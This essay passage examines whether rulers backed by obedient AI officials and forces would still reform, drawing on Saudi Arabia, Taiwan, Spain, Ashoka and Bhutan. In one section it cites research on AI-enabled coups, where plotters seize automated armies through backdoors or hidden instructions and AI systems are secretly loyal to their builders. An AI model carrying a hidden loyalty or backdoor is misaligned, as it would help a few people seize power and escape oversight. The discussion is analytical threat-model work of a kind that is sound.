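Nobody at court could stop Mohammed bin Salman's mistakes either. In March 2015 he led the country into a war in Yemen that he expected to be short. The United Nations estimated that the war had caused 377,000 deaths by the end of 2021, most of them from hunger, disease and other indirect effects. He also announced The Line, a 170-kilometre-long city in the desert. By 2024 the planners had cut the part due by 2030 to about 2.4 kilometres, mainly because of cost.

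Mohammed bin Salman still depends on human soldiers, oil buyers and American weapons, so he is less secure than a ruler with full AI enforcement would be. But his record is the most direct evidence available of what happens when elites can no longer block a reformer. He carried out reforms that earlier kings had avoided, and people who wanted more reform than he offered lost what little protection they had.

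### What changes when AI carries out the orders

Soldiers and police can overthrow a government or refuse particular orders, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that AI weakens both checks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the same point about bureaucracies.

When the president of South Korea, a democracy, declared martial law in December 2024, several commanders refused or stalled, which gave parliament time to vote it down. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* cites this case and adds that the slowness of a large bureaucracy also restrains leaders. The governors who ignored Guangxu's edicts used the same slowness against a reform.

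Rulers have also shared power because they needed people. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on why elites gave others the vote and finds that most European universal suffrage laws came around the time of major wars, when governments needed mass armies. Rulers also needed taxpayers and educated workers. Automation would reduce all of these needs and so weaken some of the best reasons a selfish ruler has had to reform.

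Researchers disagree about whether automation would make rulers safer. von Knebel expects automated armies to make coups against autocrats less likely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns of more coups, because a plotter could take over the army through a backdoor or hidden instructions. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who studied AI-enabled coups for Forethought in 2025, also worry that AI systems could be secretly loyal to whoever built them. These views are compatible if the danger is greatest while the army is being automated. During that period, a few engineers and officials with access to the systems would hold the veto that thousands of officers hold now. A ruler who got through it would be much safer afterwards.

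*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further and argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure, because a regime cannot rely on AI agents that can only simulate loyalty, honour and sacrifice, and because automation will leave many citizens unemployed and angry. The warning about reliability is fair while alignment remains unsolved. But a ruler needs obedience, whether or not the system that obeys him feels anything. Human loyalty is also unreliable, as Khrushchev found when colleagues he trusted removed him in 1964.

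Suppose AI officials do obey. Let p be the yearly chance that a ruler with human officials wants a particular reform, and b the chance that insiders block it. The reform then happens with probability p(1 − b). If a ruler with AI officials wants it with probability p′, and nobody can block it, reform becomes more likely only if p′ > p(1 − b). If p is 10% and b is 70%, that threshold is 3%. Security could cut the chance that the ruler wants the reform by two-thirds, to about 3.3%, and the reform would still be slightly more likely than before.

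This condition is easiest to meet for reforms that insiders hate but that do not harm the ruler, such as letting women drive. Reforms that limit the ruler are the hardest case, because rulers often wanted them out of fear. The condition also fails when the insiders are the ones who want reform, as in 1962, when Deng supported household farming and Mao overruled him.

The reform also has to last. AI enforcement would remove the power of officials and businesses with a stake in the reform to block its reversal. A secure ruler could free the press one year and close it the next. The same inequality applies to purges and reckless wars, for which b has sometimes been high and the damage may be impossible to undo.

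### Obeying the ruler or obeying a rulebook

The AI officials discussed so far follow the ruler's current orders, but they could instead enforce fixed rules, even against the ruler. Forethought supports a mild version for democracies, called law-following AI, in which government AI systems obey the law and not just instructions. It admits that it is unsettled which laws these systems should follow and how they should judge whether an action is illegal. Such systems would have refused to enforce an unlawful declaration of martial law, however loyal the generals were.

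Under a dictatorship, a rulebook could obstruct reform more than any group of insiders. Rules written in Riyadh in the 1980s would have kept the cinemas closed, and the crown prince could not have changed those rules by arresting or frightening people. People who can block reforms also die, take bribes and change their minds. Cixi, for example, adopted much of her nephew's programme within a few years of crushing it.

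But rules need not treat all changes alike. They could let a ruler give up powers but not take new ones, or block a purge while allowing a free press. Finnveden and colleagues at Forethought suggest that the rules could allow change through democratic votes and moral reflection. They add that AI could enforce compromises between parties who do not trust each other. Svolik says dictatorships lack this kind of enforcement, because no independent authority can make the ruler and his allies keep their agreements.

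A dictator who fears prison or death after giving up power might be more willing to leave if an enforceable agreement guaranteed his safety and no later government could break it. Such a guarantee would make it easier to reach the kind of bargain that ruling elites and oppositions have sometimes struck. Getting such rules adopted is difficult, however. A ruler who still needs allies may have to accept limits on his power in return for their support, but once AI has replaced those allies, he would accept limits only if he wanted them.

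## Taiwan and Spain: ruling groups that allowed competitive elections

A secure ruler might reopen the cinemas but is much less likely to hold an election that could end their power. Ruling groups in Taiwan and Spain held such elections while their soldiers and police still obeyed them. Taiwan's ruling party expected to keep winning. In Spain, many of the politicians who voted to end General Franco's system seem to have expected a place in whatever replaced it. Both motives depend on rulers needing other people's support, and AI enforcement could remove that need.

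### Taiwan: from an illegal party to a lost election

The Kuomintang (KMT), or Nationalist Party, ruled China until the Communists drove it to Taiwan in 1949. It governed the island under martial law and banned new parties, but opponents could stand as independents in local elections and, later, in elections for some national seats.

On 28 September 1986 a group of these independents met in a Taipei hotel and illegally founded the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP). President Chiang Ching-kuo had once run the secret police, and six years earlier a military court had imprisoned opposition leaders after a rally in Kaohsiung. This time he ordered no arrests. In October he told the publisher of the *Washington Post* that he would end martial law, and he lifted it in July 1987, after 38 years. New parties had to oppose communism and reject independence for Taiwan.

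Chiang was under pressure. The United States had recognised the Communist government in Beijing in 1979. In 1984 gangsters working with Taiwan's military intelligence murdered a critical writer, Henry Liu, in California, which angered Congress. In February 1986 crowds and mutinous officers drove out Ferdinand Marcos, the dictator of the nearby Philippines. But Chiang could have jailed the DPP's founders. Taiwan's army was loyal, its economy was booming, and the KMT still won about two-thirds of the vote in December 1986.

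Chiang Ching-kuo died in January 1988. His vice-president, Lee Teng-hui, succeeded him and took reform much further. Most members of the national legislature had held their seats since elections on the mainland in 1947 and 1948. After thousands of students occupied a Taipei square in March 1990 to demand full elections, Lee met their representatives and called a conference with the opposition. The old legislators retired by the end of 1991, and the KMT won 53% of the vote for a new legislature in 1992. Lee then pushed for a direct presidential election, which he won in March 1996 with 54%, while China fired missiles into the sea nearby.

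In 2000 the KMT split. James Soong, a popular former provincial governor, ran as an independent against the party's candidate, Lien Chan. The DPP's Chen Shui-bian won with 39% of the vote, ahead of Soong with 37% and Lien with 23%. The KMT handed over the presidency after more than fifty years in power, and won it back in 2008.

Chiang's decision looks like a change of means, since he opened the system when his party was likely to win. Lee is harder to judge. He kept reforming as the KMT's vote share fell to 46% in the 1995 legislative election, which suggests he valued elections for reasons beyond keeping his party in power. But conservatives in his own party threatened him more than voters did, so elections also served his interests.

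### Conceding in order to keep winning

In *From Development to Democracy* (2022), Slater and Wong treat Taiwan as the model case of "democracy through strength". Their theory starts from their argument in the article *The Strength to Concede* (2013) that a ruling party wants to keep ruling, and that democracy requires it to hold free elections but not to lose them.

Such a party needs two kinds of confidence before it will risk competitive elections. Victory confidence is the expectation of doing well in fair elections, which comes from a strong party organisation and a record of raising living standards. Stability confidence is the expectation that order and growth will continue under democracy, which comes mostly from a capable state. The KMT had both. A review published by Cambridge University Press (2023) describes how the party courted voters in 1989 with its record of growth and stability,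 and gave a lavish welcome to the visiting Harvard political scientist Samuel Huntington.

Confidence that it would win fair elections does not give a ruling party a reason to hold them, because a party that strong can also manage without them for now. According to Slater and Wong, leaders usually act only after a sign that their dominance has passed its peak, such as a falling vote, mass protest, an economic crisis or weaker support from a foreign patron. The best time to act is what they call the "bittersweet spot", when leaders no longer believe that repression will restore stability but do not yet expect fair elections to ruin them, and a party that waits too long misses it.

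They test the theory on twelve Asian cases, which they sort into four clusters by type of economic development.

| Cluster | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Statist | Japan, Taiwan, South Korea | All conceded, and became the most durable democracies in the region |
| Militarist | Indonesia, Thailand, Myanmar | All conceded, but coups reversed the change in Thailand and Myanmar |
| Britannia (former British colonies) | Singapore, Malaysia, Hong Kong | None conceded from strength; Malaysia and Hong Kong waited too long |
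| Socialist | China, Vietnam, Cambodia | None conceded; Cambodia waited too long |

The Cambridge review objects that the meanings of "strength" and "weakness" change from case to case. A theory this flexible could explain almost any outcome. In the theory, Singapore's ruling party is too strong to need to concede, while China's was too weak to concede in 1989 and is now strong enough but gets no signal that it should. Indonesia counts as a concession from strength even though President Suharto resigned in 1998 amid riots and an economic collapse.

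Slater and Wong partly answer this by measuring strength through organisations that take decades to build, such as the bureaucracy and the ruling party, and keeping it separate from the pressure of the moment. They also say that strength makes a concession possible but does not guarantee it. But they then need the clusters to explain why only six of the twelve cases conceded, and sorting twelve known outcomes into four groups is closer to describing them than to testing a theory. Hanelt (2023), reviewing the book in *Democratization*, also wanted clearer rules for which countries belong in the sample.

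Gammon (2023), in *Dictating democratisation*, asks whether these regimes chose to reform or were forced to. He points out that even in Taiwan and South Korea, protest left leaders to choose between reform and a crackdown that might have caused worse unrest. This pressure matters more for secure rulers than the argument over definitions, because Slater and Wong agree that it existed. They think strong regimes that face no pressure are highly unlikely to change course, though their leaders could.

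AI could give rulers better signals of their popularity but less reason to act on them. Gammon argues that China's leaders repress dissent so thoroughly that they can no longer tell how much support they have. AI surveillance could measure that support more accurately than any election. But a ruler with loyal AI forces would not have to worry, as an unpopular KMT did, about what opponents might do next.

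### Conceding to prevent a revolution

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006) that elites make concessions out of fear. In their model, a rich elite faces a poor majority that can occasionally organise a revolt. The elite could promise to share its wealth, but the poor know that the sharing will stop once the threat has passed. Giving them the vote makes the promise credible, because they can then keep demanding their share.

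A simplified version of their model shows why a promise to share may not be enough. Suppose that sharing is worth 1 a year to the poor, that they value each future year at β = 0.95 of the year before it, and that after this year's unrest a revolt is possible in only a fraction q = 0.1 of years. A dictatorship that shares only when it is in danger is then worth 1 + qβ/(1 − β), or 2.9, to them. Democracy, which shares every year, is worth 1/(1 − β), or 20. If a revolt is worth 10, the poor will revolt unless they are given democracy. If AI forces make revolt hopeless, its value falls below zero and the elite need not offer anything.

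Slater and Wong reject this account for their Asian cases, because the parties that conceded expected to survive. It fits South Africa better, where white leaders who feared mass unrest gave up apartheid in 1994 under an agreement that included redistribution.

### Spain: a parliament that voted for its own replacement

Spain is a classic case behind a third account, which the political scientists Guillermo O'Donnell and Philippe Schmitter set out in *Transitions from Authoritarian Rule* (1986). They argue that transitions begin with a split inside the regime. Hardliners believe authoritarian rule can and should continue, while softliners conclude that the regime will eventually need some electoral legitimacy and should start seeking it early. If the softliners prevail, they can bargain with moderates in the opposition, while each side restrains its own extremists. They often reach a pact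 in which each side guarantees the other's vital interests. For example, officers may get protection from prosecution, and the opposition may have its parties legalized.

Franco ruled Spain from 1939, when he won the civil war, until he died in November 1975. He named Prince Juan Carlos as his successor, packed the state's institutions with hardliners, and said that everything was "tied up, and well tied". In July 1976 Juan Carlos, now king, appointed Adolfo Suárez as prime minister. Suárez was 43 and had run the National Movement, the only legal political organisation, so the opposition expected little from him.

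Franco had tried to bind his successors with a 1958 law that declared the principles of the Movement permanent and unalterable. But a 1947 law let the Cortes, his parliament, amend or repeal any of the regime's fundamental laws if voters approved the change in a referendum. Torcuato Fernández-Miranda, the speaker of the Cortes and the king's former tutor, argued that this power covered the unalterable principles too. On that basis he helped draft the Law for Political Reform, which created a two-chamber parliament and gave all adults the right to vote for it.

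The Cortes had to approve the law, although few of its members could expect to keep their seats in a free election. Suárez first met the senior generals, who left believing that he would not legalise the Communist Party. Fernández-Miranda used a procedure that left little time for debate. Ministers lobbied members individually, and the government accepted election rules that favoured conservative rural provinces. On 18 November 1976 the members declared their votes one by one, with 425 for the law, 59 against and 13 abstaining. In a referendum the next month, 94% of voters approved it.

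Some members followed the king because he was Franco's lawful heir, and others probably hoped for a second career in elected politics. Most who hoped for one misjudged the voters. In the election of June 1977, Popular Alliance, the party of the best-known Francoist politicians, won 8% of the vote and 16 of 350 seats. Suárez's new centre party, which mixed former officials with moderate opponents of the regime, came first with 34%. Suárez had legalised the Communists before the election, which infuriated many military officers.

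Three later agreements settled the main disputes:

- The amnesty law of October 1977 freed the regime's remaining political prisoners, and also protected officials and police from prosecution for crimes of repression.
- In the Moncloa Pacts, later that month, the left accepted limits on wage rises at a time when inflation was above 20%. In return it got tax reform, more social spending and wider civil liberties.
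- The constitution of 1978 kept the monarchy but took away its power to govern, ended the official status of the Catholic Church, and allowed regions to govern themselves within a united Spain. Voters approved it that December.

Spain still had hardliners. In February 1981 armed Civil Guards seized the parliament, but the coup failed after the king ordered the army to stay loyal.

If AI officials had obeyed the head of state, Juan Carlos could have ordered the change without persuading the Cortes or fearing the army. If they had instead consulted an AI record of Franco's views, they would have recognised Fernández-Miranda's argument as a way to destroy what the laws were meant to protect. Human lawyers and legislators could accept the argument because it was technically sound and many of them no longer wanted what Franco had wanted.

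### How often were openings a mistake?

Franco meant his heirs to preserve the regime, so his choice of them was an error by his own standards. Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by mistake*, finds that most transitions to democracy involved some error. He applied eight definitions of democratisation to the period from 1800 to 2015 and found 316 episodes. Two definitions require a large rise on a scale of democracy, three require a country to cross a threshold, such as free elections in which at least half of men can vote, and three require both. He dropped 46 episodes that matched no identifiable reform, leaving 270.

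He summarised the events of each one, drawing on more than 2,000 histories, diaries, memoirs and news reports in total. He then rated whether each of five theories of deliberate choice fitted the case and whether each of ten kinds of mistake had contributed. The five-point scale ran from "very probably no" to "very probably yes", and his main results count only the top two ratings. The ranges below show how the share varies with the definition of democratisation.

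| What the evidence fitted | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| **At least one theory of deliberate choice** | **22–39%** |
| A compromise after a long deadlock | 12–24% |
| Sharing wealth to prevent revolution (Acemoglu and Robinson) | 4–6% |
| **At least one mistake by incumbents** | **67–85%** |
| Alienating the army or security services | 19–30% |
| Mishandling an election or referendum | 19–27% |
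| Making concessions that ran out of control | 8–12% |
| Choosing a leader who turned out to be a reformer or a weak defender of the regime | 7–12% |

Popular protest preceded at least three-quarters of the episodes, which seems to support Acemoglu and Robinson. But in many episodes the protesters overthrew the ruler, and the new government introduced democracy. In others the protests were about a lost war or a stolen election and had little to do with redistribution.

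Many episodes involved both deliberate choice and error, because rulers bargained only after a mistake had left them few options. Spain counts as both, since Franco chose the wrong heirs and they then made a deliberate pact. Only 6–15% of episodes fit a theory of deliberate choice and contain no clear mistake. Gorbachev is Treisman's best-known example of concessions that got out of control. His example of a mishandled vote is General Pinochet of Chile, who called a plebiscite on his own rule in 1988, certain he would win, and lost.

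Treisman disagrees with Slater and Wong about such cases. Slater and Wong grant that no party can foresee the result of a reform, but they call it a "reversible experiment" that strong leaders can stop if it goes badly. Treisman mentions Lee Teng-hui among the leaders whose parties came to regret them, since KMT veterans expelled him after his presidency. Each account fits part of Taiwan's story, because Chiang took a reasonable risk in 1986 and Lee, who later led the party, increased that risk.

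*Shock to the System* (Miller, 2021), another large study, gives ruling parties more credit. Of the 139 transitions it examined, more than nine in ten either followed a violent shock, such as a coup or war, or involved an established ruling party that democratised through elections and later regained power. These results are compatible with Treisman's, since a ruler can blunder into a war, and a party can misjudge an election and later regain power.

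#### How far to trust the coding

Treisman defines a mistake broadly, as any choice that gave a ruler a worse expected outcome than another feasible choice would have, judged by the true probabilities rather than the ruler's beliefs. This includes choices reasoned perfectly from bad information, but not sensible gambles that failed or decisions to give up power to avoid bloodshed. The definition is useful for thinking about forecasts, but applying it requires judging what would have happened otherwise. Treisman knew that all of these rulers had lost or shared power, which may have made their decisions look worse than they were.

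As a precaution, he did not count a supposed mistake if avoiding it would have required much of the earlier history to be different. His *Online Appendix* (2020) reports a check in which an assistant recoded 14 randomly chosen episodes and, like him, classed 12 of them as democratisation by mistake. But the assistant worked from the same sources and knew how each episode ended. The best protection is that half of all the episodes contained at least two mistakes, so many would still count if he had misjudged one.

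A more serious limit is that Treisman studied only cases in which democratisation happened. Autocrats who survive also make mistakes, and nobody has counted how often. Suppose mistakes occurred in 74% of openings, his average, and in a share m of all comparable periods. An opening is then (0.74/0.26) × (1 − m)/m times as likely with a mistake as without one, which is about 11 times if m is 20% but only 1.2 times if m is 70%. Treisman makes no general causal claim, and in a later essay for *Asterisk* he adds that a dictator's mistakes in a poor country are more likely to bring another dictator than a democracy.

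### Would better forecasts keep regimes closed?

If most regimes democratized because their rulers made errors, accurate AI forecasts might have prevented most of those transitions. Pinochet would have cancelled his plebiscite, and the Francoists who hoped to win seats in 1977 would have known how few they would get. AI enforcement would also make the remaining errors less dangerous to rulers. Other members of the junta say that Pinochet demanded emergency powers after he lost and that they refused. AI forces that obeyed only him would have kept him in office.

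One reply is that rulers often received good warnings and ignored them. In 1848 Louis-Philippe of France asked Adolphe Thiers to form a government, rejected his plea to extend the vote, and lost his throne. When ministers warned President Moussa Traoré of Mali of unrest, he accused them of panicking for nothing. Franco noticed Suárez's "dangerous" ambition but let him rise. Better forecasts will not make rulers less arrogant, which is a good reason to doubt that AI would eliminate political mistakes. But AI could still protect rulers who make them, because arrogant rulers fall when soldiers defect or crowds win, and AI forces could prevent both.

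Accurate forecasts would also correct the opposite error of refusing a timely concession, which Treisman finds contributed to 9–15% of openings. Well-informed rulers might therefore concede more often, but they would choose concessions that keep them in power. Thiers's reform, for example, would have raised the electorate from about 0.5% of the population to 0.8%.

Forecasts could still help rulers who, like Gorbachev in his later years, want a freer system. Such rulers seem uncommon. Treisman's average for openings with no clear mistake, under a leader still in place when the reforms began, is 23%. That figure overstates how many rulers acted freely, because about two-thirds of these leaders had reasons outside the five theories, including foreign occupation and international pressure. A few rulers, such as Bhutan's king, did give up power by choice. Forecasts would also have helped Suárez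 and Juan Carlos once they were in office, but the two men would have been much less likely to get there if Franco had known what they would do.

### A party that needs no voters

The KMT allowed elections partly because it expected to win them. A party that AI keeps in power does not need to win elections, so even being sure of victory would give it no reason to hold them.

Slater and Wong's theory suggests a reply. The KMT did not strictly need voters in 1986 either, since it could have kept ruling by force for years, but its leaders also wanted legitimacy with their own people and the Americans. Some secure rulers will probably want people to support them freely, even if they do not need that support. AI would make it safer to seek, because it could prevent riots and coups during the campaign, which would raise the party's stability confidence.

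This motive could produce elections, but it is a weak basis for democracy. A party that wants applause can hold a vote and cancel it if the result embarrasses it. Myanmar's generals allowed competitive elections in the 2010s, lost them by landslides, and took power back in a coup in 2021. They needed soldiers to do it and met fierce resistance. A party with AI forces could reverse an election within hours, without needing soldiers. Its election would be a real concession only if it first gave up the power to annul the result, for example by having the AI forces obey whoever won.

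Pacts have a similar limitation. Spain's amnesty reassured officials who might otherwise have fought to keep the old regime, but a guarantee of this kind only makes it safer to give up power, and rulers still need a reason to do so. The Francoists had something to gain from a settlement because they faced strikes, their leader had died and the king wanted change. A party that AI keeps in power would have much less to gain from one.

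## Ashoka and the fourth king of Bhutan: rulers who acted on conviction

The politicians who opened up the political systems of Taiwan and Spain mostly hoped to do well in elections. Jigme Singye Wangchuck, the fourth king of Bhutan, ended his own absolute rule even though he stood to lose most of his power and many of his subjects begged him not to. More than two thousand years earlier, the Indian emperor Ashoka won a war, publicly regretted it and spent much of his reign preaching kindness. AI enforcement would leave moral conviction intact as a motive, so it matters how much conviction changed what these two men did and how long the effects lasted.

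### Ashoka's regret for Kalinga

Ashoka ruled the Mauryan empire, which covered most of the Indian subcontinent, from about 268 to 232 BCE. In about 261 BCE he conquered Kalinga, an independent state on the east coast. He later had messages to his subjects carved on rocks and pillars across the empire. In the Thirteenth Rock Edict, as translated in Access to Insight's *The Edicts of King Asoka*, he reports that 150,000 people were deported, 100,000 were killed, and many more died from other causes. These round numbers may be inflated, but the historian Lahiri, in *The King and Kalinga*, still thinks the war was very large.

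Ashoka declares "deep remorse" for the conquest. He is pained most that the victims included people who had lived well and treated their parents, friends and servants properly. He adds that even a thousandth of those losses, or about 100 of the people killed, would now pain him. He asks his descendants not to plan new conquests, or at least to be merciful in any they make.

In the same edict, Ashoka threatens the forest peoples inside his empire. He tells them that he has the power to punish them despite his remorse, so they should be ashamed of their wrongs "and not be killed". He does not offer to free Kalinga or send the deported people home.

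Nobody forced Ashoka to publish his apology. Patrick Olivelle, a scholar of Sanskrit, says in The Wire's interview *Ashoka Was Strong Enough to Say He Was Sorry* that without Ashoka's own words historians would not know that the war took place. But Ashoka was careful about who read the apology. At the two sites in Kalinga, engravers carved two other edicts in place of the Thirteenth, according to History of Odisha's *The 13th Major Rock Edict of Asoka*. In these, Ashoka calls all men his children, tells local officials to stop imprisoning people without cause, and assures peoples beyond the border that they need not fear him. Lahiri suspects that Mauryan officials were treating Kalinga harshly and that its neighbours expected to be next. The omission suggests that Ashoka was still thinking about how to hold his empire, though he may also have been sincere.

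### What he changed and what he kept

Ashoka called his programme *dhamma*, which in his edicts roughly means right conduct. Thirteen years after his coronation, he appointed dhamma officers to promote it among people of every religion. They also visited prisons and sought the release of prisoners who were old or had families to support. Livius' *Ashoka's Rock Edicts* shows him forbidding animal sacrifice and saying his kitchen, which once killed hundreds of thousands of animals a day, now kills only two peacocks and sometimes a deer. He later protected a long list of species, including parrots, bats and porcupines.

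Ashoka wanted followers of every religion to be free to settle anywhere, and he asked people to listen to one another's doctrines and praise their own with restraint. His officers looked after Buddhists, Brahmans, Jains and the Ajivikas, another ascetic sect.

Olivelle's *Ashoka: Portrait of a Philosopher King* (2023), as quoted by ThePrint, calls Ashoka "a penitent but not a pacifist". He kept the army, and the Fifth Rock Edict lists soldiers among the people his dhamma officers worked with. He also kept the death penalty, but about eighteen years after Kalinga he gave condemned prisoners a three-day stay so that their relatives could appeal or the prisoners could prepare for the next world.

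Ashoka's goals seem to have changed. Indian political theory defined a king as someone who wishes to conquer, but Ashoka wrote that he wanted glory only for getting his subjects to practise dhamma. He never proposed to share power, though, and all his reforms were compatible with absolute rule. An emperor protected by AI could have made the same reforms without having to plead with lazy and bad-tempered officials to carry them out.

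### Did the war convert him?

In the Thirteenth Edict, Ashoka says only that he came to feel a strong inclination towards dhamma after conquering Kalinga. In the popular story, the slaughter there turned a cruel king into a Buddhist. In another inscription, Ashoka says that he has been a lay Buddhist for more than two and a half years, and that he was not very zealous at first but became so after more than a year of visiting the monks.

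Olivelle concludes that Ashoka was already a "so-so" Buddhist before he became a committed one. He dates the Kalinga war to about a year and a half before Ashoka became more zealous, close enough for the two to be connected, but notes that Ashoka never links them. Historians have long disagreed about the order of events. Raychaudhari, in *Political History Of Ancient India*, writes that the view that Ashoka converted before the war comes from a Sri Lankan chronicle and from assumptions about how quickly his zeal grew. The writer Sanjeev Sanyal doubts that the war played any part in the conversion.

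Within about two years, Ashoka's message changed again. He was now teaching a general morality, and his fourteen major rock edicts mention Buddhism only in passing. Olivelle speculates that someone at court told him he could not rule such a varied empire as a Buddhist, or that Ashoka himself wanted something larger than Buddhism. Other scholars, according to Open's *Ashoka*, a review of Olivelle's book, have interpreted dhamma as a way to hold the empire together. If that was its main purpose, a ruler with AI forces would have had less use for it.

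The slower version of the story is more hopeful than the legend, because any ruler could have long conversations with monks. A ruler whom nobody can challenge may never fight another war, and we should not wish for a conversion that requires 100,000 deaths. But Ashoka's zeal followed both the war and the conversations, so we cannot tell from his inscriptions whether the conversations alone would have been enough.

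### What survived Ashoka

Ashoka wanted his words to last as long as the sun and the moon. His dynasty lasted only about fifty years after his death, until a general killed the last Mauryan emperor. Olivelle thinks any religious harmony Ashoka achieved did not last long either. People eventually forgot how to read the script of his inscriptions, and nobody deciphered it until 1837. His ideas had a more lasting influence than his institutions. His support raised the prestige of Buddhism, and Olivelle argues that he helped give the Indian concept of dharma its moral content.

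Ashoka left few institutions to continue his policies. The dhamma officers served the emperor, and no rule obliged the next emperor to keep them. He could only appeal to his sons and great-grandsons, and warn that those who neglected his example would do evil.

AI officers could have gone on teaching Ashoka's dhamma for thousands of years. That would have saved many animals and perhaps many prisoners, but also fixed one man's moral views in place. According to the review in Open, a state programme of preaching and policing is a form of authoritarianism even when its aims are kind. Ashoka wrote that persuasion had achieved much more than his regulations.

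Other rulers' religious changes have narrowed tolerance as well as widened it. In 313 the Roman emperor Constantine, who had recently turned to Christianity, agreed with his co-emperor to let people follow any religion. He then increasingly favoured the church, and by the end of the century his successors had banned pagan sacrifice. Constantine's nephew Julian tried to restore the old gods in 361 but died within two years, and Christian emperors followed him. Akbar, a Muslim who ruled the Mughal empire in India, abolished the special tax on non-Muslims in 1564 and invited scholars of many faiths to debate at his court, but his great-grandson Aurangzeb brought the tax back in 1679.

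### A king who ended absolute monarchy

Bhutan is a small, mainly Buddhist kingdom in the Himalayas, between India and China. The Wangchuck family has reigned there since 1907. Jigme Singye Wangchuck became king in 1972, at 16. His father had abolished serfdom, created a National Assembly and given it a regular vote of confidence in the king, but the assembly dropped that vote early in the son's reign.

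In 1981 the new king set up committees to involve local people in running their districts. The largest step before the constitution came in 1998, when he transferred his executive powers to a council of ministers elected by the assembly. Sinpeng's *Democracy from Above* describes how he also restored the vote of confidence. If two-thirds of the assembly voted against a king, he would have to abdicate in favour of his heir.

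In September 2001 he ordered a committee to draft Bhutan's first written constitution. The government sent the draft to every household in March 2005, and the king and the crown prince toured the country to explain it. That December the king announced that he would step down and that Bhutan would hold national elections in 2008. He abdicated in December 2006, aged 51, and his son, Jigme Khesar Namgyel Wangchuck, completed the change. About 80% of voters took part in the election of March 2008, in which one party won 45 of the 47 seats in the National Assembly. The new king signed the constitution in July.

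Bhutan's constitution requires kings to retire at 65. Parliament can remove a king who deliberately violates the constitution if three-quarters of its members vote for removal and the public agrees in a referendum. Changing the rules on the monarchy also requires a referendum. The king still makes the top appointments, but Taipei Times (2008) reported that he must consult elected officials about them. He also remains commander of the armed forces. Himal Southasian's *A constitutional order in Thimpu* criticised the draft constitution for leaving the king unanswerable in court and giving an assertive king room to act.

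### Subjects who objected

In *Democratization by decree*, Turner, Chuki and Tshering (2011) find that most of the usual explanations of democratisation do not fit Bhutan, where neither the elite nor the public pressed for it. They attribute the change to a strong state and a leader who used it to transform the system.

According to *The Constitution*, an account by Kinga, a member of the first elected parliament, the main concern at the public meetings was that it was too early for parliamentary democracy. Members of the elite repeatedly pleaded with the king to reconsider. The king had promised a referendum on the constitution, but the government never held one, because of concern that voters would reject it. The draft did not go to the old National Assembly either, for a similar reason. The king therefore used his absolute power to impose a democracy that his subjects might have voted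 down.

*The Monarch's Gift* (Bothe 2012) gives reasons to doubt what people said at those meetings. Bothe interviewed 160 citizens in a rural area and 37 members of the elite. Bhutanese law had treated criticism of the authorities as treason, punishable by prison or exile. The government had apparently stopped using these punishments by then, but people still feared them. In private, some complained about having to do unpaid work for members of the king's extended family. Some villages fined people who missed meetings.

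People who have learned that loyalty is a duty will probably beg the king to stay whatever they think. Both their pleas and their earlier silence are therefore weak evidence that they didn't want democracy. In *Democracy Still Taking Root in Bhutan*, written years after the first election, Turner thought it was still unclear whether citizens had fully accepted the democracy the king had given them.

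Bhutan's elite disliked the fourth king's reform but carried it out, whereas the Guangxu Emperor's governors had ignored reforms they disliked. AI officials would also obey, so whether reform happened would depend on the ruler's own motives.

### How secure was the king?

The fourth king was very secure at home. Gallenkamp (2012), in *When Agency Triumphs Over Structure*, argues that he never faced serious pressure from inside or outside the country and was free to choose the timing and path of reform. Bhutan had no organised opposition to bargain with. In December 2003 he personally led the army against Indian militants who had camps in the southern forests. He could have used the emergency as an excuse to postpone the constitution, but he did not.

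The kingdom itself was less secure. China had taken over Tibet in the 1950s. In 1975 India absorbed Sikkim, a neighbouring Buddhist monarchy, after its Nepali-speaking population led demands for political change. Bothe argues that Bhutan's leaders feared the same fate because Bhutan also had a Nepali-speaking minority, the Lhotshampa. The government made everyone adopt the dress and etiquette of the dominant Buddhist culture. When Lhotshampa protested in the late 1980s, the government used the army against them. About 100,000 people, roughly a seventh of the population, fled or were driven out.

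Many of the refugees campaigned from abroad against Bhutan's lack of democracy, and Bothe counts their campaigning as indirect pressure for reform. In Nepali Times' *Surprise and suspicion greet King Jigme*, Teknath Rizal, one of their leaders, dismissed the draft constitution as dust thrown in the eyes of foreigners. The king may have hoped that a constitution would repair his reputation, but that does not explain why he gave up so much more than foreign governments asked for.

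Bhutan depended on India for defence, aid and trade. India did not openly demand democracy, but it appeared to reward the change. Bothe notes that Indian aid rose by 50% immediately after the drafting began. A new treaty, signed in 2007, dropped Bhutan's obligation to follow India's advice in foreign affairs.

Maoist rebels began an insurgency in Nepal in 1996, mass protests forced King Gyanendra to give up direct rule in April 2006, and Nepal abolished its monarchy in 2008. Gallenkamp argues that Bhutan's king was not reacting to this, because his reforms began long before Nepal's monarchy started to crumble. The dates mostly support Gallenkamp. The reforms of 1981 came before the insurgency, and the king announced his abdication four months before Gyanendra gave up direct rule, so Nepal's troubles at most led Bhutan's king to move faster.

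Sinpeng calls the reform "pre-emptive", because the king assumed that absolute monarchy would have to end some day and preferred to end it peacefully. That makes Bhutan an imperfect test of how a fully secure ruler would behave. The king did not need to reform to keep his throne, but he had reason to worry about what would happen to the country after him. In this respect he resembles the ruling parties that conceded from strength, though unlike him they meant to keep governing.

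### Why he gave up power

Unlike Gorbachev, the fourth king of Bhutan shows little sign of having changed his goals in office. Sinpeng says that by the early 1980s the king already expected Bhutan to move away from absolute monarchy. He treated democracy as part of good government, and good government as a means to what he called Gross National Happiness. Democracy was a new means to his goal, which was the country's welfare rather than his own power. A ruler who changes only his means can therefore still give up power, if he never valued it for its own sake.

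His main argument was that a system that depends on one person will eventually get a bad ruler, however carefully the royal family raises its children. Suppose each new king has a 90% chance of being a good ruler. The chance that seven in a row are all good is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. If reigns last 25 years, Bhutan would more likely than not have a bad king within 175 years.

An ageless king would not need an heir, so this argument would be much weaker. But the king also warned that a good ruler's intentions can change. An ageless king with a 0.4% chance of turning bad each year would run about the same risk over those 175 years. The outcome would also be worse, because a bad king who ages eventually dies. So a secure ruler who cared about the country would still have a good reason to accept limits, but he would have to admit that he might become the danger himself.

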